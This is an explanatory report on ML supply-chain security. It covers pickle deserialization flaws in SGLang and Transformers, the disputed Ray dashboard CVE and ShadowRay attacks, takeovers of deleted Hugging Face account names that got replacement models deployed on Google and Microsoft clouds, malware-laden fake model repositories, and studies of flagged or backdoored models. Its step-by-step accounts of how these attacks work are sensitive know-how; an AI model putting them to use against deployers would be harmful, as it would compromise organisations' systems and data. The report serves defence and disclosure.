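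CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes another flaw, in a backup feature for models that SGLang runs across many processors. When an operator enables the feature, it opens an unauthenticated socket on a network address and passes whatever arrives to pickle. CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and published without a patch. It noted that the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the code, but the setting that keeps pickle in use for internal messages was still on by default. CERT/CC advised users to turn that setting off and keep the server away from untrusted networks.

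SGLang's developers still release new versions and have repaired several of these flaws. They seem to have been repairing pickle calls one at a time as researchers find them, while the rewrite that would remove this whole class of flaw remains unfinished. Neither of CERT/CC's notes mentions the file adapted from vLLM, so it is unclear whether the developers completed the repair that Oligo called incomplete.

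Sarathi-Serve is closer to abandonment, though nobody has announced it. Microsoft describes it as "a research prototype". Its main appeal is speed. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, the paper that introduced its method, reports 2.6 times higher serving capacity than vLLM for one model on a single graphics card, and larger gains in some other setups. A company with a large bill for graphics cards might well try it, and the licence doesn't prevent the company from using the prototype to serve customers.

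In June 2026, ecosyste.ms showed that the repository was not archived and had no numbered versions. By late October, ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listed 34 commits, only one of them from the previous year. The last change to the repository was on 8 January 2026, two months after Oligo's article, and the one new commit came from Amey Agrawal, who wrote more than half of all the commits. That commit may be the repair, but ecosyste.ms doesn't record what commits contain.

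Even if Agrawal repaired the flaw, existing users would be unlikely to hear of it. People get the server by copying its repository, which 68 GitHub accounts have forked. The project has no version numbers for a scanner to compare, so a team that took its copy in 2024 would have to go back to the original page and compare the code. Ecosyste.ms links no installable package to the project, so there are no download figures to estimate the number of users from. The project also pins PyTorch to version 2.2.2, which keeps out any security fixes PyTorch has published since.

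The prototype's authors presumably did their job, which was to demonstrate a method and publish the code so that others could check it. Microsoft had the means to repair the server, and Oligo's article named it publicly. But neither Microsoft nor the authors had promised to maintain it, and the only warning users get is that the code is called a prototype. A company that puts it into production takes on the maintenance, perhaps without realising it.

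### Ray and the flaw that its maintainer disputes

Sarathi-Serve also installs Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Amazon employees demonstrated Ray as the replacement for TorchServe, and the company behind it, Anyscale, has always maintained it actively. Ray has its own long-running dispute over an unauthenticated connection. Anyscale knew about the reported flaw and could have changed the code, but denied that it was a flaw.

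In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported that anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network could submit a job, and so run a program on the cluster, without a password. The report became CVE-2023-48022, published on 28 November 2023. The maintainers had already fixed the other four reported bugs, but two days later, in Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), they declined to treat this one as a vulnerability, or even a bug.

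They argue that Ray exists to run whatever code its users give it, on as many machines as they like. Anyone who can reach the dashboard is by design allowed to run code, so running it gives them no new power. Network rules therefore have to keep outsiders away from the cluster. Ray's security documentation makes whoever provides the platform responsible for the network and advises against running untrusted code.

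Anyscale also worried that users might trust built-in passwords as a "facade of security" and neglect the network rules they needed. The company acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree and committed to adding authentication in a future release as an extra layer.

This is a respectable argument, and the vLLM maintainers' advice to keep the cluster on a secure network rests on much the same idea. The CVE Program has partly accepted it. *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is labelled "Disputed" and includes Anyscale's position. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered a second record, NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, because Ray's new authentication was off by default. That record was withdrawn within a week, on the grounds that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the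 record conflicted with the existing one.

Many operators didn't put up the barrier that the argument depends on. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray clusters since late 2023 to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials and data. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described a new campaign by a different group, still active when they published on 18 November 2025. They counted more than 200,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of these were decoys set up to observe attackers, and a reachable server is not necessarily compromised. To run their code, the attackers only had to submit jobs through Ray's ordinary interface.

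Vulnerability databases handled this awkwardly. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* scores the flaw 9.8 and includes the note "there is no solution available yet". It lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected, so a scanner using that range would miss releases after 2.49.2 but before 2.52.0, the first version with token authentication. An engineer who got an alert would find no version to install and a note that the vendor considered the report irrelevant. The useful response was to check the firewall, which package version scanners don't do.

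Ray's developers eventually added the check, which Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* on 21 November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale had committed to building it. When the check is on, each request must carry a token, a secret string shared by every machine in the cluster. At first operators had to switch it on themselves. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turned it on by default for clusters on a single machine, though one of the commands for starting such a cluster only gives a warning and continues if no token exists. According to Ray's development documentation, the default applies to every cluster from version 2.61.

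Tokens would have stopped the attacks that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe, in which strangers submitted jobs with no credentials. But Anyscale's point about the network still holds. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted over ordinary web connections, so its documentation still warns operators not to expose a cluster directly to the internet.

If Larkfield follows Amazon's example and moves its classifier to Ray Serve, its protection will depend on which version it pins. On a cluster of several machines running versions 2.52.0 to 2.60, an engineer has to switch on authentication by hand and copy the token to each machine. Versions before 2.52.0 have no token authentication, so only the company's network rules keep strangers from submitting jobs.

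## Deleted Hugging Face accounts whose model names others could claim

Pinning the server determines which code Larkfield runs, but the base model comes separately from Hugging Face, where engineers usually request models by name. For years, when a publisher deleted its account, a stranger could register the same name and put a different model there. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had done this and that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had deployed the replacements.

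### How a name leads to a model

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the author and the model, separated by a slash. The author is the account of a person or organisation, and no two accounts can have the same name at the same time. The model is a Git repository, which records changes to its files as commits. When an engineer's code loads a model by name, Hugging Face's library downloads whatever the hub currently has under that name, in its latest version unless the code specifies another.

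Unit 42 found that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, others could register its name. Suppose the research group behind Larkfield's base model loses its funding and deletes its Hugging Face organisation. This also removes the model, so the next time Larkfield retrains its classifier, the download fails with error 404, "not found". If somebody then registers the group's old name and uploads a model under the old title, the download works again, but it fetches the new model. An engineer who saw the error appear and then disappear might well assume there had been an outage.

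Existing code may show no error if the group transferred its model to another account before deleting its own, for example when it joined a larger institute. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (code 307), and the redirect still works after the group deletes its old organisation. But the old name is then free, and if a new owner publishes a model under it, that model takes precedence over the redirect. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* notes that this kind of takeover is less likely to arouse suspicion because there is no downtime.

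A replacement model saved with pickle could run its publisher's code on Larkfield's machine. The Safetensors format prevents this, but the replacement might still be a worse model, or one trained to misbehave, and Larkfield would be fine-tuning its classifier from it.

### What Unit 42 tested

Customers build and run machine-learning models on Google's Vertex AI platform. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets them deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and a green check mark means Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Unit 42 compared the catalogue with Hugging Face and found several models still listed as verified although their authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

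The researchers registered one of those authors' names and published a model under the original title, with code that would connect to their own servers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they got access to the environment running it. This was a dedicated container with limited reach inside Google's cloud, so the test did not show that an attacker could access other customers' data.

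They repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, and again found several names they could claim and gained access. This time they had the same permissions as the customer's endpoint, the running service that answers requests to the model. Unit 42 calls this an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. How far an attacker could go from there would depend on how broadly the customer had set those permissions. The researchers removed their code from both models afterwards.

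Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also offered several models whose names were open to reuse. Unit 42 describes no test there.

To see how common the problem was outside the cloud catalogues, the researchers searched GitHub for code that fetches models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name was available. They found thousands of vulnerable repositories, including some well-known ones. One popular project used a claimable name as a default setting, so anyone who didn't choose a model would have got that one. The researchers also found claimable names in model cards (the descriptions published with models), documentation and example notebooks, from which people copy code.

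Unit 42 gives no exact count and hides the names of the projects, understandably, since a list would have helped attackers, so it is hard to tell how many people were exposed. Much of the code on GitHub is old experiments that nobody runs, and thousands of repositories may mean far fewer working products. The report describes the researchers' own tests and no attacks by criminals. It also advertises security assessments sold by Palo Alto Networks. The two cloud tests are much stronger evidence than the repository count, because the replacement model ran in both.

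### What Google and Microsoft changed

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors no longer exist on Hugging Face and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them. This deals with most of the problem in Model Garden. But if somebody registers an abandoned name between two scans, a scan that looked only for missing authors would pass the model. Unit 42 doesn't describe the scan in enough detail to tell whether Google also checks for a change of owner.

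Unit 42 also told Microsoft, but reports no change there. Microsoft has since started a collection of Hugging Face models, which is still in preview. According to Hugging Face (2026), Microsoft downloads each model's weights once, checks them against the published model card and stores them in Azure, and customers deploy from that copy. A later change of owner on Hugging Face would not affect the stored copy. The collection accepts only Safetensors files and excludes models that need their own code to load, unless somebody has reviewed that code. The article doesn't mention Unit 42's findings, and it covers only the new collection, not every model in Microsoft's catalogue.

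### Hugging Face's rule on old names

Hugging Face had known about the problem for about two years. In October 2023, *Tens of thousands of developers were potentially impacted*, a report by the security company Legit Security, described the same kind of takeover for renamed accounts. The company's researchers renamed a test account and found that others could claim the old name immediately. Using archived copies of the site, they found tens of real accounts whose old names were also available. They took over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account now called "ai-forever", whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total.

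Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for retiring popular names. The mechanism had not retired this one, and staff added it to the blocklist by hand after the report. Legit Security heard nothing more about whether the mechanism had changed.

The risk probably has not changed much. Unit 42 wrote in September 2025 that it "still exists". Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, a study of applications on three model hubs with data up to December 2025, state that Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted accounts. They urge hubs to restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does. Hugging Face fixed several of the flaws they reported, but the paper doesn't list name reuse among the fixes. The June 2026 entries in Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) don't mention it either. It appears that anyone can claim a deleted name unless Hugging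 Face has put it on a blocklist, which outsiders can't see.

Gu and colleagues also found a form of reuse that doesn't require the same account name. Hugging Face gives each Space, an application hosted on its site, a web address made by joining the account name and the application name with a hyphen. Since names can contain hyphens, different pairs of names can produce the same address. After an owner deletes a Space, someone else can get its address, and any website that embeds the Space will display that person's page. The researchers found 152 websites that embed Spaces, and nine were exposed in this way. Deletions are common. The researchers counted 5,069 Spaces deleted in 30 days in spring 2025.

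### Debian and the account called "debian"

Even when no account has been deleted, an account's name is weak evidence of who controls it. Christian Kastner noticed an organisation called "debian" on Hugging Face and didn't know whether it was controlled by any member of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of the Linux operating system. He asked on a Debian mailing list in May 2025 (Kastner, 2025, *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*).

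A week later, Kastner had contacted Hugging Face and set up a temporary organisation, "DebianOrg", that people registering with a debian.org email address would join automatically. Kastner could not join the existing "debian" organisation this way and concluded that nobody had linked it to Debian's domain. Later that month, Kastner reported that Hugging Face had transferred the "debian" name to the Debian project.

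Hugging Face handled the request well, but did so as a favour. In an undated forum thread, *Claiming inactive username*, a user who wanted an unused name was told that the company doesn't remove inactive accounts or transfer their names. GitHub has a similar policy. It gives names to whoever registers first and won't release them for inactivity, though it considers trademark complaints. On both sites, somebody unconnected with an organisation can hold its name for years, so downloaders need other evidence of who runs an account.

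People rely on account names because a name alone often identifies the right owner. Gu and colleagues found that 4,329 of the 8,462 Hugging Face organisations that had published at least one Space shared a name with a GitHub organisation. They compared only the names, so some of those pairs may have different owners.

A link to an email domain is better evidence, because only Debian can hand out debian.org addresses. Hugging Face has offered to verify organisations since at least 2023. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) listed verification among the company's defences and found that, as a whole, they were incomplete or not widely adopted. In June 2026 the company also began letting automated build systems publish models without a stored password or token. This leaves attackers fewer credentials to steal, but does not help downloaders check whether an account belongs to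 the organisation it is named after.

A model's popularity doesn't show that it is safe. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks an account called "Open-OSS" had published a copy of its description along with a malicious script, which infected Windows computers with software that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers may have inflated those numbers. Microsoft's new collection also draws its candidates from trending models, though the fake should have failed its check for custom code.

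If a component list identifies a model's supplier only by account name, someone else could claim that name after the account is deleted. Datasets made of links have a similar problem when the linked web domains expire.

### Who should have acted

The departing author could have prevented a takeover by keeping the empty account, since nobody can register a name that is in use. An author who renamed an account would have had to register the old name again to protect it. But authors had little reason to know this. In March 2025 Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* set out who may rename or transfer a repository but did not cover what happens to the old name if the account behind it disappears. Authors can also have good reasons to delete everything, and a research group that gave its model away owes Larkfield very little.

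Only Hugging Face can close the gap for everybody at once. It knows which accounts people have deleted and how often others downloaded their models. Permanently retiring every deleted name would annoy people who made a mistake when naming an account. In the forum thread *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, staff delete misnamed accounts on request, telling one user to "feel free to start over". Hugging Face could avoid most of that conflict by giving a new owner the account name but blocking any model title that the previous owner had published and other people had downloaded. Old code would then get an error instead of a stranger's model. GitHub already lets old code fail in one such case. According to its *Renaming a repository*, a workflow that uses an action (a reusable build step) from a renamed repository fails because GitHub doesn't redirect it. *Hugging Face appears to be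 hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, so the decision may soon be Nvidia's.

Hugging Face may not have promised anything about names, but after the 2023 report it could no longer call the problem unforeseen. Its own safeguard had also missed popular accounts such as "sberbank-ai".

Google and Microsoft had a more direct responsibility to their customers because they selected the models, displayed them in their own catalogues and were paid for running them. Google's check mark indicated whether a model would deploy, but customers could easily have taken it to mean the model was safe. A company that already lists a model can easily check that its author's account still exists, as Google's daily scan shows, but keeping its own copy of the model is a more complete solution.

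Developers could have protected themselves by pinning the models they fetched, which according to Legit Security was Hugging Face's official advice in 2023. The advice is sound, but it protects only developers who have heard it and pin every model they use, including those that other people's code fetches. The thousands of repositories that Unit 42 found suggest that many developers had not done this.

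### What pinning prevents and what it costs

To pin a model, an engineer adds a commit's identifier to the line of code that downloads the model. Git computes the identifier from the files and their history, so if a stranger takes over the model's name, their repository will have no matching commit and the download will fail. Pinning to a label such as "main" or "v1" doesn't give this protection, because the new owner can create the same label.

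A failed download is much better than a malicious one, but it can still stop a product that fetches its model whenever it starts. A company can avoid this by keeping a private copy on its own storage or in an account it controls. Unit 42 recommends this for sensitive systems, after a thorough check of the files, because a copy would keep any problems in the original.

| How Larkfield gets the model | If a stranger takes the name | If the publisher deletes the model | If the publisher repairs the model |
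|---|---|---|---|
| By name alone | Gets the stranger's model | Download fails | Gets the repair at the next download |
| By name and commit | Download fails | Download fails | Keeps the old version |
| From a private copy | Not affected | Not affected | Keeps the old version |

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that duplicating a model on the hub squashes its history into one commit, so a private copy made this way will not contain the original's commit identifiers. Unless Larkfield records the original commit when it makes the copy, it may be unable to show later which version it has.

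The last column shows the drawback of pinning. If the research group discovered that its weights were in a dangerous format, or that its training data contained a backdoor, it could publish a corrected model. Code that fetched the model by name would get the correction at the next download, but Larkfield's pinned code would keep loading the flawed version. A scanner would probably not report the new version, so somebody at Larkfield would have to check the model's page now and then and decide whether to move the pin.

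Before moving the pin, Larkfield should compare the two versions on old messages, as it would when changing servers. Once the publisher has deleted its account, pinning has no drawback for Larkfield because there are no further repairs to miss. But Larkfield itself will have to fix any flaws in the model or replace it.

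## Flagged models and patched libraries that stay in use

Pinning also keeps a model in use after a security scanner has found something dangerous in its files. The publisher still has the account and the name still leads to the right model, but the model's page now carries a warning that the code downloading it never displays. Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 flagged models through other people's software to learn how often developers go on using them (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, October 2026).

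### Where the flagged models turn up

Hugging Face's model pages show results from several scanners, including one from the security company Protect AI, which had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Nguyen and colleagues collected every model that Protect AI's database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. Some of these models have files, such as malicious pickles, that can run code when a program opens them. Others have a backdoor built into their structure or contain unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

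The researchers then searched GitHub for each model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. To find derivatives, they read the `base_model` tag, where a publisher can name the model theirs is built on. They also searched the code of Spaces, which are applications hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | Flagged models that appear there | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
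| Packages published from those repositories | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories |
| Derivative models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

Most flagged models don't appear in any public code that the search could find. Use of the rest is very uneven, with four models accounting for 206 of the 419 derivatives. Ultralytics' YOLO11, which recognises objects in images, accounts for 100 of those.

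These counts can be too low or too high. The search misses private code and names that a program assembles while running, so Nguyen and colleagues consider their figures a lower limit on exposure. But it also counts every mention of a name, even if the program never loads the model.

### A practice model in 449 repositories

The study's main example is *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student*, a small classifier published on Hugging Face by a user called lxyuan. It sorts text in twelve languages into positive, neutral and negative, and a company like Larkfield might well use it to spot angry customers. lxyuan made it by distillation, training a small "student" model to copy the answers of a larger "teacher".

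The model seems to have started as an exercise. The dataset already had labels, but lxyuan ignored them "for the sake of example". Training took 33 minutes in May 2023. The training software wrote the model card, including a reminder to proofread it, which is still in the card's source text. The software also saved the weights as `pytorch_model.bin`, a file that uses pickle.

By the time of the study, the model had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared 594 times in 449 repositories, more often than any other flagged model's, excluding those made for testing. It also appeared in 82 Spaces. The model's 24 derivatives had 11,925 downloads, over half the total for all 419 derivatives in the study. Protect AI's scanner had flagged the model as PAIT-PYTCH-100. According to the scanner's database, which Palo Alto Networks now hosts, that code means the scanner detected a PyTorch file that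 can run arbitrary code when loaded.

Nguyen and colleagues name two established projects that mention the model. One is Activepieces, an office automation tool, which names it in a Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images from the same repository. The researchers write that five repositories ship images containing the model, but their method only links a repository to the packages it publishes, and they don't describe checking the images for the weights. The Activepieces plugin is written in TypeScript, which has no built-in way to open a Python pickle, so it probably sends text to a copy of the model on someone else's server. If so, a company that runs the image never opens the flagged file.

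The other project, the text-processing library Spark NLP, republishes models from Hugging Face for its own users. One entry, *Multilingual distilbert_base_multilingual_cased_sentiments_student_pr_1_pipeline pipeline DistilBertForSequenceClassification from Lyubka* (2025), has almost the same name as lxyuan's model but credits Lyubka. It may be a retrained version or a copy. The entry doesn't direct engineers to lxyuan's page, where the scanner's warning appears.

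Model names also get lost on Hugging Face. Someone uploaded a copy of lxyuan's model in a change titled *Upload 2 files*, with the weights in a format for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. The configuration file lists lxyuan's model as the source, but the study's search would have found this copy only if the uploader had also filled in the `base_model` tag.

Of the 24 derivatives the researchers did find, only four had moved to Safetensors. The others kept the `.bin` format. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of them, and several of those they had checked carried warnings about functions named in their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original model's vulnerability may have spread to these models.

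The unsafe format has certainly spread, but a hidden command is less likely to have spread with it. Fine-tuning software reads the numbers from the old file, adjusts them and writes a new file. A command in the old file would run on the engineer's machine when the software reads the file, but it would normally not appear in the new file unless its author had written it to copy itself there. Anyone who copies the old file passes the command on. A fault in what the model has learned is in the numbers and usually survives some further training.

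### What a flag and a mention prove

The flagged model that GitHub projects mention most is `hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline`, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories. Developers use this test file to check automatically that their code still works. Hugging Face made and published it, so the flag is unlikely to mean that somebody planted malware in it.

Many other flags may be equally harmless, because a pickle file can call functions for innocent reasons. Neither the study nor the model card describes a harmful command in lxyuan's file. Nguyen and colleagues refer once to "confirmed malicious artifacts", but in their ethics section they treat the flags as indicators of risk, not proof of bad intent. The evidence supports the more cautious reading. JFrog, another company that scans the hub, counted only models with "real, harmful payloads" in an older survey, *Data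 Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, and found around 100. It used a different scanner at a different time, so the two totals don't give a reliable ratio, but 100 is far fewer than 16,977.

Scanners also miss some dangerous files. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can build pickle files that get past PickleScan, a widely used checker. A company therefore can't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a model is safe.

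For the second half of the study, the researchers kept only mentions in Python source files that were not tests. That left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories, or about a sixth. The filter was probably too strict, since it seems to exclude notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code), where many people load models.

Within those files, the researchers looked at how the code opened 289 of the models. They found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter for its flaw, and by their rules all but one lacked protection. In 272 places, the developer had called a function that, according to the researchers, has no safeguard against unsafe files. In 261, a safeguard existed but the developer had left it out or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved unsafe operations in Keras and TensorFlow models. None of the recurring patterns they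 extracted from the code included a check of a file's signature or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

These 553 places are the study's best evidence that the problem reaches working code, but the risk at each one depends on the library version installed. The rules count a call to PyTorch's `torch.load` as unprotected if the developer didn't set `weights_only`, the option that refuses anything except weights. That is correct for older versions. Newer versions load only weights by default, as Unit 42 points out, so the same call is much safer. A project such as Sarathi-Serve, which pins PyTorch 2.2.2, doesn't get the new default.

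Nguyen and colleagues didn't run any of the code, partly because running thousands of untrusted programs is expensive and dangerous. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it offers no evidence that anyone could exploit these uses. They also thought the rules for spotting vulnerable uses resembled the patterns the study used to find models. The 553 places are therefore best read as code that would run an attacker's commands if the file were really malicious and the installed library didn't stop it.

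### Who hears about a flag

A publisher can easily resolve this kind of flag by uploading the same weights as Safetensors and removing the old file. It is less clear who tells the publisher. In *PAIT-TCHST-300*, its help page for one type of flag, Protect AI advises users to switch to a safer format or, failing that, to tell the model's creator that the model failed the scan. Reporting is therefore left to users who happen to read the page, and a publisher who has stopped maintaining the model may not answer.

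Developers who already use the model are also unlikely to hear of the flag. Dependabot alerts project owners to vulnerable packages, but Nguyen and colleagues found no equivalent for models, and no library that warns a developer when the model being loaded has a flag. They suggest adding a warning or an approval step to the function that many libraries use to download from Hugging Face. Hugging Face controls both the function and the scan results, so it is in the best position to do this.

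If Hugging Face passed on every flag, developers would get warnings about its own test files and would soon ignore the warnings. Warnings would work better if they covered only files in which someone had confirmed a harmful command, which requires people to examine the files. Carrying the flag over to models derived from a flagged one would also help, at least as a prompt to scan them.

Developers who discuss such problems often don't find a remedy. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the same three researchers gathered 312,868 security-related posts from GitHub and Hugging Face and studied 753 of them closely. They found that fixes for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect, unlike fixes for problems in software.

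### Transformers: repaired in nine days, announced 81 days later

Software libraries have clearer owners. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, employs people to work on it and releases new versions often. Its fixes protect users only once they install them, and there is unusually good data on how quickly users did so after a flaw from 2026.

Some models come with their own Python code, and Transformers has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether the library may run it. The setting is off by default, and many companies forbid engineers to turn it on. In 48 of the places that Nguyen and colleagues examined, a developer had turned it on for a flagged model. But from August 2025, a model's configuration file could make Transformers fetch and run code from another repository without warning, even with the setting off. The security company Pluto Security found this flaw, which is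 recorded as CVE-2026-4372.

According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, Hugging Face introduced the flaw in version 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025, while tidying up related code. The researchers reported it on 23 February 2026 through the bug-bounty platform huntr, whose automated triage closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024. They then reached Hugging Face through a private GitHub advisory. Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, nine days after the first report.

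Hugging Face's release notes mentioned only "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine fixes, with no severity or CVE number. The CVE Program's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026) appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the repair. Until then, scanners that relied on CVE records could not detect the flaw.

A short advisory on the day of the release, giving the severity but not the method, would have served users better than delaying the notice. There is a case for delay, since a detailed notice also informs attackers, and users need time to upgrade. But users who don't know that a release fixes a security flaw have no reason to hurry, and attackers who followed the project's code could read the proposed change, titled "Fix kernels security issue", from 2 March.

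Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between the flaw's introduction and its repair. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports this as the number of downloads of vulnerable versions with a package called `kernels` installed. The attack requires that optional package, but the 232 million also includes downloads by people who didn't have it. Over the same period, `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads, less than one per cent as many.

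Neither number is a count of vulnerable machines. Automated builds inflate downloads, as they do for TorchServe, and a company may build one container image and start it on a thousand servers. Pluto Security argues that the need for `kernels` concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the package is common on machines with graphics cards, where companies keep valuable data and passwords. That is plausible but can't be confirmed from the download figures. An attack would also have required someone on a vulnerable machine to load a malicious model. Two days after the record appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note to it saying the agency knew of no exploitation.

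The same download data are more useful for tracking adoption of the repair, because repeated downloads affect both old and new versions. Repaired versions overtook vulnerable ones on 5 April, 32 days after the release. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, or 7 to 8 million. Most of that time passed before the CVE record appeared, so the figure mainly reflects what people do without being told to upgrade.

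Some of them may also have found the upgrade hard. The record and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* both list only 5.3.0 as the fixed version. Three of the six most-downloaded Transformers releases of all time belong to the vulnerable 4.57 series, and their users have to move to a new major version to get the fix, which usually means changing some of their own code. A company that can't upgrade quickly can uninstall `kernels` if it doesn't need the package, since Pluto Security found that the attack doesn't work without it.

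The databases also mark every release before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security found that releases before 4.56.0 don't contain the vulnerable code. Only about 35% of Transformers downloads in the six months were of vulnerable versions, so most were of older ones. If Larkfield had pinned version 4.50, it would have avoided a mistake introduced in a newer release, but its scanner would still report a critical-sounding flaw that its copy doesn't have.

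Even software with an active owner isn't always fixed quickly. On 18 December 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, published two other Transformers flaws with the label "0Day", which it uses for flaws the vendor has not yet fixed. Both allow an attacker to run code if the victim opens or converts a malicious file. The programme had submitted the first, described in *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025), to a bug-bounty platform on 4 November 2024, more than thirteen months earlier. It had reported the second, described in *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), on 14 October 2025 and asked for news of it in November. The trouble Pluto Security had with huntr suggests one way such reports can stall.

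### Diffusers: the same safeguard fails again

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, has the same `trust_remote_code` setting. In 2026 the security company Zafran found several ways to bypass it. Zafran's *FaceHugger Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers Open Door to Supply Chain Attacks* groups them under three CVE numbers, two rated 8.8 for severity and one rated 7.5.

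According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), Diffusers checked the setting in the function that downloads a model, not at the point where the library runs the model's code. The check never happened if a program loaded the model another way, such as from its own disk. Another flaw let somebody get code past the check by changing the files between the two steps in which the library fetched a model. In Zafran's tests the gap between the steps lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports Zafran's view that an attacker who controlled a popular model could still catch some victims by making the change briefly and undoing it.

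Hugging Face moved the check to the step that loads the code, which should also stop routes that nobody has found yet.

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | CVE record published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 (Transformers) | 23 February 2026 | 4 March, version 5.3.0 | 24 May |
| CVE-2026-44827 (Diffusers) | 19 March | 1 May, version 0.38.0 | By 14 May |
| CVE-2026-45804 (Diffusers) | 19 March | 1 May, version 0.38.0 | 15 July |
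| CVE-2026-44513 (Diffusers) | Date not published | 1 May, version 0.38.0 | 14 May |

Hugging Face took about six weeks to repair the flaws, but users learned of two of the three within two weeks of the repair. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives a July date for the third, while Infosecurity Magazine gives May for all three. The same release fixes all three flaws, so a company that upgraded in May because of the first records was already protected against the last. Zafran published its full account on 27 July and said that Hugging Face had acknowledged a similar flaw in Transformers.

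People download Diffusers about seven million times a month, and other products that depend on it have to pass the repair on to their own users. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) counts 399 packages on PyPI that depend on Diffusers, directly or through another package. Companies that sell collections of open-source software also have to check their own copies. Red Hat, one of the largest, opened *Bug 2477491 (CVE-2026-44827)* (2026) on 14 May to track one of the flaws. When it last changed the entry, on 9 July, the status was still "NEW" and the field for a repaired version was empty. Red Hat may have updated its products without filling in that field, but customers could not have learned this from the entry.

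### How 52 projects handle old versions

The Transformers figures cover everyone who installs that one library. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the public repositories of 52 open-weight language models and the packages they use. Of the 52 models, 33 had a file listing the package versions they needed, and 25 of those files allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Transformers was the worst case, with 18 of its 22 listed versions vulnerable.

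The files specify either an exact version or a range, such as "4.28 or later". Of the exact pins, 19.8% pointed to a vulnerable version, and 28.5% of the ranges included one. The vulnerable ranges probably matter less, because Python's installer normally picks the newest version a range allows, which often has the repair, while an exact pin keeps installing the vulnerable version. As with the flagged models, a vulnerable package is dangerous only if the project uses the part with the flaw, and Liu and colleagues didn't test for that.

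They also searched each project's history for accepted changes that dealt with a vulnerability. Of the 100 they found, 79 only moved a dependency to a newer version. Half of these updates came within 11 days of the repaired version's release, but the slowest took 502 days. Those times describe only the projects that made such updates. All 100 changes came from 9 of the 52 projects, and more popular projects had more of them. Some of the other 43 may never have needed such a change, or may have updated a package without mentioning security, which the search would have missed. But many were probably published alongside a paper or a model release and then left as they were.

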